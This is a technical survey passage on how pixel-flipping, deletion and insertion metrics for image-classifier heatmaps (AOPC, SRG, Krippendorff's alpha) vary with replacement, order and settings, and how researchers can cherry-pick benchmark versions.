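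*Poly-CAM* (2022) and *What Pixels Are Enough?* both subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. On a small vision transformer, *What Pixels Are Enough?* reports 0.822 for insertion and 0.257 for deletion, a gap of 0.565. If the two tests use different fills, a random ordering may no longer have a gap of zero. Different results can also give the same gap, such as 0.9 and 0.4 or 0.6 and 0.1, so both scores are worth reporting.

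These scores have also become training targets. *Learn to Rank* (2026) replaces the sorting of pixels with a smooth approximation, so that a heatmap method can be trained directly on deletion and insertion. A good score on those two tests is then weaker evidence for the method, because it was trained to get one.

### Comparing different networks

A confident network tends to have high curves whatever the heatmap, which improves its insertion score and worsens its deletion score. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) compared ordinary image networks with networks trained to resist small malicious changes. A high score is good for insertion and bad for deletion, yet the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.86, so a heatmap that did well on insertion was likely to do badly on deletion. The paper suggests that both scores may have reflected the networks' confidence more than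 the quality of the heatmaps.

AOPC has the same weakness. Edin and colleagues extended their comparison of two linear models to two that combine inputs with "or" and "and", and calculated the lowest and highest possible AOPC for each. A score of 0.6 means something different for all four:

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Position of 0.6 in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
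| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| $0.7\,(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.6 | 1 |
| $0.7\,(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 | Below the range |

The last column is their normalised score:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Unlike raw AOPC, the normalised score stays the same if all of a network's scores double.

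Finding the exact limits requires searching all $N!$ orders of $N$ features. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues used a beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the best $B$ at each step. This takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model.

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models on five collections of text. Normalising AOPC changed the ranking of the models considerably but hardly changed the ranking of explanation methods within a model. On one collection of news articles, the rank correlation between MoRF results before and after normalising was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. They also found eleven published studies that had compared raw AOPC across models.

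The same arithmetic works for images, but it is harder to carry out. With 625 patches and a beam of 5, finding the limits for a single photograph would take about 2 million runs. A beam of 5 may also be too narrow. The news articles needed 1,000, perhaps because some words matter only when they are removed together, and neighbouring patches of a photograph often duplicate each other with the same effect. If the photograph were divided into only 16 large squares, there would be 65,536 combinations of missing squares, few enough for an exact search with a fixed fill.

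The upper limit is also harder to interpret for photographs. Edin and colleagues mostly replaced words with a mask symbol that the models had been trained with. Most image networks have no equivalent, so a search for the most damaging order might find the pattern of replaced pixels that most disrupts the network's output. A normalised score would then measure how close a heatmap comes to an adversarial attack.

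### Adding the size of the relevances

All these scores use only the order of the relevances, so adding the same constant to every pixel's relevance doesn't change them, as Walker and colleagues point out. But adding the constant can make a sharp heatmap nearly uniform.

Their magnitude-aligned score compares two curves. One is the network's output $M_k$ after $k$ steps, rescaled to run between 0 and 1 and forced never to change direction. The other is the share of the total relevance used up so far:

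$$D_k = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} |R_i|}{\sum_{i} |R_i|}$$

For insertion, the score is the average of $M_k$ minus the average gap $|M_k - D_k|$. For deletion, where a lower score is better, the average gap is added instead.

Suppose four pixels have relevances of 8, 1, 1 and 0, and inserting them in that order gives outputs of 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1. The cumulative share of the relevance is also 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1, so the gap is zero and the score is 0.925. Adding 5 to every relevance gives 13, 6, 6 and 5. The order and the outputs stay the same, but the average gap rises to 0.2 and the score drops to 0.725.

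In one of Walker and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a warplane, a version of integrated gradients scored 0.992 on the output alone, ahead of guided backpropagation at 0.975. After the gaps were subtracted, guided backpropagation led by 0.908 to 0.809. Walker and colleagues consider this reversal correct because guided backpropagation's heatmap looks much less noisy, but that is closer to a judgement of plausibility than of faithfulness.

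They also found that their score ranked heatmap methods more consistently from image to image. On ImageNet with a ResNet-101, agreement was 0.378 for ordinary deletion and 0.678 for their version, where 1 is perfect. But a score that always ranked concentrated heatmaps higher would also be consistent. Their score also ignores signs, so it cannot be used to check whether a heatmap separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

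Ancona and colleagues proposed Sensitivity-n, which takes the size of the relevances into account without using a ranking. It removes random groups of $n$ pixels and correlates each group's total relevance with the drop in output. Edin and colleagues note that redundant evidence is a problem here too, because when the same evidence appears twice, no two relevances can match both the effect of removing one copy and the effect of removing both.

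### Stability and sensitivity to the class

*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (April 2025) examines the heatmaps themselves, without changing any pixels. For one image, it computes a heatmap for every class, scales each so that its relevances add up to 1, and places them side by side as the columns of a matrix. A singular value decomposition then describes how strongly this matrix can stretch its inputs in different directions. The results are the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$

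The analysis separates two properties. Stability, $1/\sigma_1$, is low when a heatmap contains large positive and negative relevances that mostly cancel, which usually look like noise. Target sensitivity, $\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$, reflects how far heatmaps for different classes can differ. Multiplying the two gives a combined score. Two pixels and two classes are enough to show how it works:

| Heatmap for class 1 | Heatmap for class 2 | Stability | Target sensitivity | Combined score |
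|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (3, −2) | (−2, 3) | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 |

The first pair of heatmaps is stable but identical for both classes. The last pair differs between classes, but relevances that cancel each other out dominate it.

The paper compared this score with pixel flipping on 100 MNIST digits and 100 ImageNet photographs, inpainting 5 per cent of the pixels. It varied an LRP setting called $\gamma$, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. Raising $\gamma$ made the heatmaps more stable and less specific to the class. Both scores were best at intermediate values, so pixel flipping partly reflects both stability and class specificity. With a noisy heatmap, some of the pixels changed early are irrelevant, and with a heatmap that is the same for every class, some of them may matter only to other classes.

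The preferred values were close on the digits, at 0.04 for the combined score and 0.07 for pixel flipping. On the photographs they were further apart, at 0.04 and 0.3, and the paper uses the heatmap at 0.3 as its example of one that is stable but has low target sensitivity. Pixel flipping thus appears to penalise noise more reliably than it penalises similarity between the heatmaps for different classes, which makes sense because it tests one class at a time. With each method at its best setting on the photographs, LRP tied with SmoothGrad for first place under pixel flipping but came last of three on the combined score.

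The combined score has a larger weakness of its own, since it can't detect swapped heatmaps. Swapping the two in the second row of the table would leave the score at 1.41, even though each class would then have the other's heatmap. Pixel flipping could detect the swap because it runs the network on the changed image.

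## Whether different versions of the test rank heatmaps alike

Researchers mostly use pixel flipping to decide which heatmap method is best. The order in which pixels are changed, the patch size and the replacement values all affect the scores, but this would matter little if every version of the test ranked the methods the same way. Several groups have checked whether the rankings agree by running many versions on the same heatmaps.

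### Agreement from one image to the next

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrows its approach from psychological testing, where researchers check whether a test gives consistent results before asking whether it measures the right thing. A test must be consistent to be valid, but consistency isn't enough, since a scale that always reads two kilos too high is consistent and still wrong.

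The experiment used one small network trained on CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixel images and compared four heatmap methods: sensitivity maps; the derivative times the pixel value, which equals LRP on this network; deep Taylor decomposition, which gives only positive relevance; and SHAP, which estimates a pixel's average contribution across many combinations of the other pixels. It also included an edge detector, which does not use the network. In each of the 10,000 test images, the experiment changed up to 100 individual pixels, about a tenth of the image, to either the mean colour or random colours.

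With MoRF, the derivative times the pixel value did best when the replacement was the mean colour, and SHAP did best when it was random colours. The LeRF ranking was the same for both replacements, but it was the reverse of the MoRF ranking. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and the derivative times the pixel value came last.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest why heatmaps that trace edges do badly with MoRF but well with LeRF. MoRF paints the pixels along the edges first, and painting them in the mean colour changes an edge's contrast but leaves its outline visible. LeRF starts with large plain areas, which these heatmaps give low relevance and which contain little evidence.

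The other reason is that a probability cannot exceed 1. SHAP and the derivative times the pixel value also produce negative relevances, and LeRF removes those pixels first. Removing evidence against a class should raise its probability, but the network already gave 59 per cent of the images a probability above 0.99, which left little room for a rise. With LeRF, the two methods did worse than a random order over all images, but better than random on the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less. Recording the class score instead of the probability would have avoided this limit.

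Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether the test ranks the methods in the same order on every image. They treated each image as a judge who ranks the heatmap methods, and measured the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ measures how much the images' rankings actually differ, and $D_e$ how much they would differ if the ranks were assigned at random. Complete agreement gives $\alpha = 1$, and random rankings give about 0. Suppose one image ranks three methods 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2. The squared differences between each method's two ranks are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. The average squared difference over all pairs of the six ranks is 1.6, so $\alpha = 1 - 0.67/1.6 = 0.58$. If the second image reversed the order completely, $\alpha$ would be −0.67. With thousands of images, $\alpha$ nearly equals the average rank correlation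 between two images' rankings.

The table gives the results for the four heatmap methods without the edge detector.

| Order | Pixels changed | $\alpha$ with mean colour | $\alpha$ with random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF | 20 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| MoRF | 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF | 20 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| LeRF | 100 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, because its rank varied less than those of the real methods. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. A user who knows which heatmap method ranked first on one photograph therefore has little basis for predicting which will rank first on the next.

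Low agreement between images is less of a problem for averages. If $\alpha$ is the average correlation between two images' rankings, the average ranks from two separate sets of $N$ images should have a correlation of about

$$\frac{N\alpha}{1 + (N-1)\,\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.13$, this gives 0.75 for 20 images and 0.94 for 100. A study with thousands of images can therefore get a very stable average ranking from a test that is almost useless on a single image. Tomsett and colleagues' averages had very narrow confidence intervals. The reversal between MoRF and LeRF is more serious because using more images would not remove it.

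A low $\alpha$ may also partly reflect real differences in how well the methods work on different images. One method may be better on frogs and another on trucks, and the statistic can't separate such differences from noise in the test.

Gomez and Mouchère tried to raise $\alpha$ by combining their training on masked images with a changed training objective meant to make the network less overconfident. Across five data sets, eight scores and twelve heatmap methods, $\alpha$ rose by 0.07 on average, but the effect varied a lot. On the car photographs, $\alpha$ rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for one score but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for another. On the bird photographs, they used the deletion score to compare four methods that work by covering parts of the image. RISE came first on about 60 per cent of the images with the ordinary network and on more than 80 per cent with the specially trained one.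 A benchmark on the specially trained network would therefore need fewer photographs to identify RISE as the best of the four.

### Other data sets and other replacements

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* repeated this kind of analysis on eight data sets, from MNIST to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. For most scores, agreement between images was highest on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. Agreement was mostly low on the other data sets, but it did not fall steadily as the images got larger.

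The best method also depended on the data. The paper compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP that builds on DeepLIFT and takes much more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 per cent of the images for most scores. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most images for almost every score. A ranking on digits may therefore not hold for photographs. The networks also differed between datasets, so the images may not be the only cause.

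Changing what replaced the pixels seemed to matter less. On ImageNet, MoRF scores using the mean colour had a rank correlation of 0.87 with scores using a blur and 0.85 with scores using noise. The paper concludes that different replacements give largely redundant information, and advises choosing one that suits the data instead of running them all. But its noise was mild, ranging only from the mean colour to one standard deviation above it, while Tomsett and colleagues used the full range of colours.

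These correlations, like the paper's correlations between MoRF and LeRF, are calculated across images for one heatmap method at a time, so they can't show that two replacements agree on the best method. Suppose method A scores 1, 2 and 3 on three images with one replacement and 3, 4 and 5 with another. Method B scores 2, 3 and 4 with the first and 1, 2 and 3 with the second. The correlation is perfect for both methods, but B does better with the first replacement and A does better with the second.

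In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) calculated their correlations in the same way. They tested eight heatmap methods on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For deletion and insertion, they used the mean colour, uniform noise or a blur with $\sigma = 5$, and replaced either single pixels or the 9 by 9 area around the most relevant remaining pixel. They report average correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between versions of the same test, and conclude that the settings affect the scores but have only a limited effect on how the heatmaps rank.

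Their supplement also gives the average scores for every version, so readers can compare the methods directly. The table shows four of the eight methods on ResNet-50. Lower deletion scores are better.

| Replacement | Unit | Integrated gradients | LRP | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | Pixel | **0.059** | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Mean colour | 9 × 9 area | 0.085 | **0.075** | 0.077 | 0.172 |
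| Noise | Pixel | **0.061** | 0.069 | 0.095 | 0.167 |
| Noise | 9 × 9 area | 0.083 | **0.074** | 0.075 | 0.164 |
| Blur | Pixel | **0.234** | 0.304 | 0.335 | 0.387 |
| Blur | 9 × 9 area | 0.306 | 0.313 | **0.288** | 0.391 |

The bold scores are also the best among all eight methods. Three different methods win, depending on the version, but the full order is fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.90 between any two of the six versions. Using noise instead of the mean colour makes almost no difference. When areas are changed instead of pixels, integrated gradients loses first place, whichever replacement is used. This fits the earlier suspicion that integrated gradients benefits from scattering its pixels.

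Changing from deletion to insertion affects the ranking far more. With single pixels and the mean colour, the deletion and insertion rankings of the eight methods have a correlation of about −0.56. Integrated gradients is first for deletion and sixth for insertion. AdaSISE, which uses the network's activation maps as masks and produces smooth heatmaps, is first for insertion and fifth for deletion.

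Vandersmissen and Oramas attribute this to how concentrated the heatmaps are. To check, they blurred the heatmaps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, the two methods with the sparsest heatmaps. For integrated gradients, blurring improved the insertion score from 0.50 to 0.55 but worsened the deletion score from 0.059 to 0.134. For SmoothGrad, it improved the insertion score from 0.39 to 0.57 and worsened the deletion score only slightly, from 0.101 to 0.109. So part of the conflict between the two tests comes from how concentrated the heatmaps are, regardless of where they place the relevance.

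The two 2024 papers also disagree about how the two orders are related. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* treats one of the two tests as redundant. Vandersmissen and Oramas say that they first adjusted their scores so that the directions matched. They found that deletion and insertion scores had correlations of −0.64 to −0.72, and concluded that the two tests reflect opposite ideas of a good heatmap. These correlations are across images, so the network's confidence may explain them. Photographs that the network recognises easily tend to have high curves in both tests, just as confident networks do.

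### Forty versions of the test

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared whole rankings of methods. In their opening example, the order of sensitivity maps, LRP and integrated gradients depends on whether they filled removed segments with content from random training photographs or used a diffusion model.

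| Place | MoRF, training photographs | LeRF, training photographs | MoRF, diffusion | LeRF, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Sensitivity maps | Sensitivity maps | LRP |
| 3 | Sensitivity maps | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Sensitivity maps |

With MoRF, integrated gradients comes first with one replacement and last with the other. With LeRF, it is the other way round.

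Their main experiment compared six heatmap methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs, using 40 versions of the test. The versions combined five replacements, four numbers of segments (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two ResNet-50 networks trained by different procedures. The replacements were diffusion, training photographs, the mean colour of the data set, a colour drawn from the photograph itself, and Telea's inpainting.

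The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings with MoRF and 23 with LeRF. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone could promote any method by choosing the version in which it does best. The number of rankings somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because two methods with nearly equal scores can swap places and create a new ranking, and 100 photographs are not many for separating close methods.

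### How much a replacement disturbs the network

Blücher and colleagues measure how much each version of the test disturbs the network when no heatmap is involved. They remove segments in random order and average the probability of the original class over the whole curve. They then average over images and random orders to get $\bar f_{\text{rand}}$, which they call the R-OMS score, short for "reference out of model scope". They treat a high score as a sign that the network's outputs on the changed images are reliable.

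They then varied one choice at a time and recorded how much the reliability score changed. The typical spread was 0.188 for the replacement, 0.074 for the number of segments, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the segments' shape. These numbers depend on which options they included, since five replacements ranging from a flat colour to a diffusion model can differ more than two similar networks.

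Diffusion had the highest reliability scores, while content from training photographs had low ones. Blücher and colleagues think the contradiction between the old and new content confuses the network. In a separate test on a vision transformer, they found that diffusion affected the network about as much as leaving out its tokens, which needs no replacement content.

Simple replacements disturbed the network less when the image was divided into a few large segments, while inpainting and diffusion did better with many small ones, because small holes are easier to fill convincingly. Segments that followed the outlines of objects raised the reliability score for simple replacements and lowered it for the two kinds of inpainting. Blücher and colleagues think the outlines may reveal information about the object when the fill is simple.

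However, a high reliability score does not guarantee a good test. If the program replaced every pixel with its original value, the network's output would never fall and the score would be as high as possible, but the test would be worthless. Diffusion may score well partly because it paints the missing ear back onto the dog. The score measures how much of the network's original prediction survives, so a fill can score high either because it is neutral or because it restores the evidence.

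The reliability score does identify versions of the test that have gone wrong. At low scores, the random order regularly beat established heatmap methods, with both MoRF and LeRF. The MoRF rankings agreed with each other most at high scores. The reliability score had a correlation of 0.79 with how close a MoRF ranking came to the most common one, compared with 0.57 for the number of segments. For LeRF, the reliability score's correlation was only 0.45, and the rankings were most consistent at medium scores.

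### Whether combining both orders cancels the replacement

Blücher and colleagues explain this difference by the room that each order leaves for a heatmap to do better than chance. They measure the lead over a random order separately for the two ends:

$$\text{MRG} = \bar f_{\text{rand}} - \bar f_{\text{MoRF}}, \qquad \text{LRG} = \bar f_{\text{LeRF}} - \bar f_{\text{rand}}$$

MRG and LRG stand for most relevance gain and least relevance gain. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so MRG can't exceed $\bar f_{\text{rand}}$, the average of the random curve, and LRG can't exceed $1 - \bar f_{\text{rand}}$. If a harsh replacement lowers that average to 0.1, even a perfect heatmap can beat random by only 0.1 with MoRF, but by up to 0.9 with LeRF. A gentler replacement keeps the average higher, which raises the limit for MoRF and lowers it for LeRF.

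The measurements agree with this. As the reliability score rose, the MoRF curves of different heatmap methods moved further apart (a correlation of 0.88) and the LeRF curves moved closer together (−0.92). The same pattern helps explain the opening example. Filling in pixels from training photographs disturbs the network a lot, while filling them in by diffusion disturbs it little, so LeRF with training photographs and MoRF with diffusion can separate the methods most. These two versions give the same ranking, with LRP first and integrated gradients last.

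The symmetric relevance gain adds the two leads, so the random curve cancels:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{MRG} + \text{LRG} = \bar f_{\text{LeRF}} - \bar f_{\text{MoRF}}$$

This score has an upper limit of 1 whatever the random curve looks like. With it, the 40 versions produced 7 rankings instead of 17 or 23, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking. For LRP, the variance across the 40 versions was 0.0110 for MRG, 0.0128 for LRG and 0.0005 for their sum. These variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two leads, so when a version of the test reduced LRP's lead at one end, it increased the lead at the other end by almost the same amount.

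The combined score, SRG, can depend on the replacement, so Blücher and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it is independent of it. For a linear score without limits, a heatmap's lead is the same at both ends, so SRG is twice MRG and ranks the heatmaps in the same way. The correct ranking still depends on the replacement. In the earlier example with a black, a grey and a white pixel, the right order was white, grey, black when the replacement was black, and black, white, grey when it was white.

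| Order of removal | SRG when painting black | SRG when painting white |
|---|---|---|
| White, grey, black | 2 | −1 |
| Black, white, grey | −0.75 | 1.75 |

Each order scores best with its own replacement and worse than a random order with the other. Combining MoRF and LeRF deals with curves that have reached a floor or ceiling, but it does not change which evidence a given replacement removes.

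An experiment in the paper's appendix shows the same effect on a real network. Blücher and colleagues made heatmaps from Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP estimates. A segment's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when it is added to every possible combination of the other segments. Calculating it requires filling in the missing segments, so the heatmap also depends on the choice of replacement. They made heatmaps with four different replacements and tested each heatmap with all four. The table gives the difference between each heatmap's SRG and that of the heatmap made with the same replacement as the test.

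| Replacement in the test | Heatmap with mean colour | With training photographs | With the image's own colours | With inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | −0.001 | −0.011 | −0.044 |
| Training photographs | −0.065 | 0 | −0.061 | −0.072 |
| The image's own colours | −0.007 | +0.002 | 0 | −0.036 |
| Inpainting | −0.070 | −0.048 | −0.062 | 0 |

The heatmap made with the same replacement method as the test ranked first in three of the four tests and almost tied for first in the other. The heatmap made with inpainting ranked first in the inpainting test and last in the other three. With MoRF alone, the differences were at most 0.015, so combining the two orders did not remove the advantage of a matching replacement.

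The mismatches were still too small to change the main conclusion. In the final comparison, which used inpainting and 25 segments, the mismatched Shapley heatmap, which used the mean colour, scored 0.40, compared with 0.35 for LRP, 0.25 for sensitivity maps and 0.23 for integrated gradients. Shapley heatmaps take far more computation than LRP, which needs only one backward pass through the network. Their lead is also not surprising because, like the test, they are made by removing segments and recording the output.

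Vandersmissen and Oramas's scores allow a separate check, because insertion minus deletion equals SRG for single pixels and is close to it for areas. By this combined score, LRP beats integrated gradients in all six versions, while by deletion alone integrated gradients wins in four and LRP in two. Combining the orders therefore gives a more consistent answer for this pair, and that answer agrees with Blücher and colleagues.

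Across all eight methods, the average rank correlation between versions is 0.72 for the combined score, lower than the 0.90 for deletion alone. The difference comes from the two blurred versions. Without them, the figures are 0.90 and 0.92 respectively. Vandersmissen and Oramas note that a completely blurred photograph still had an average probability of around 0.3 for its class, so neither curve could use the whole range from 0 to 1. The combined score therefore needs a replacement that removes most of the evidence for the class. Some of the gaps between methods were also tiny, so small changes could reorder them.

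Rong and colleagues' ROAD test ranks heatmap methods much the same with and without retraining. They also compared the MoRF and LeRF orders. According to Blücher and colleagues, both Rong and colleagues and Tomsett and colleagues observed that the two orders can rank methods differently.

### Choosing the settings to get the desired winner

Researchers have no known correct heatmap to tune the test against, and trying every setting takes too much computation. They therefore tend to copy settings from similar studies, which still leaves them a wide choice. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) describes an attack that exploits this freedom, in which someone makes innocent-looking changes to the settings until the evaluation gives the result they want. It reports large changes in the outcome for several data sets, networks and heatmap methods.

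Such an attack would be hard to detect from the published paper, because every setting could be one that earlier studies had used. From the deletion scores above, a supporter of integrated gradients could cite the result for single pixels and the mean colour, a supporter of LRP the result for 9 by 9 areas and noise, and a supporter of SmoothGrad the result for areas and blur. A researcher who tries a few versions while developing a method and keeps the one that gives good results ends up with the same bias, even without bad intentions.

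As a defence, *From Flexibility to Manipulation* proposes ranking heatmap methods across many settings instead of relying on one. A simple way is to average each method's rank. Over the six deletion versions, integrated gradients and LRP tie for first with an average rank of 1.83, and SmoothGrad follows at 2.67. The average rank is a fairer summary than the ranking from any single version, since none of these three methods consistently ranks first.

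Averaging makes the result harder to manipulate, but someone still has to decide which settings to include. If the list contained only the three versions with 9 by 9 areas, LRP and SmoothGrad would tie at 1.67 and integrated gradients would drop to 2.67. A list with many similar settings would also count much the same result several times. Researchers can reduce this freedom by fixing the list before they see any results, or by using someone else's. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, by Duan, Li and colleagues, offers Meta-Rank, an open platform with a ready-made list. It tests eight heatmap methods on six types of network and four data sets, with both MoRF and LeRF.
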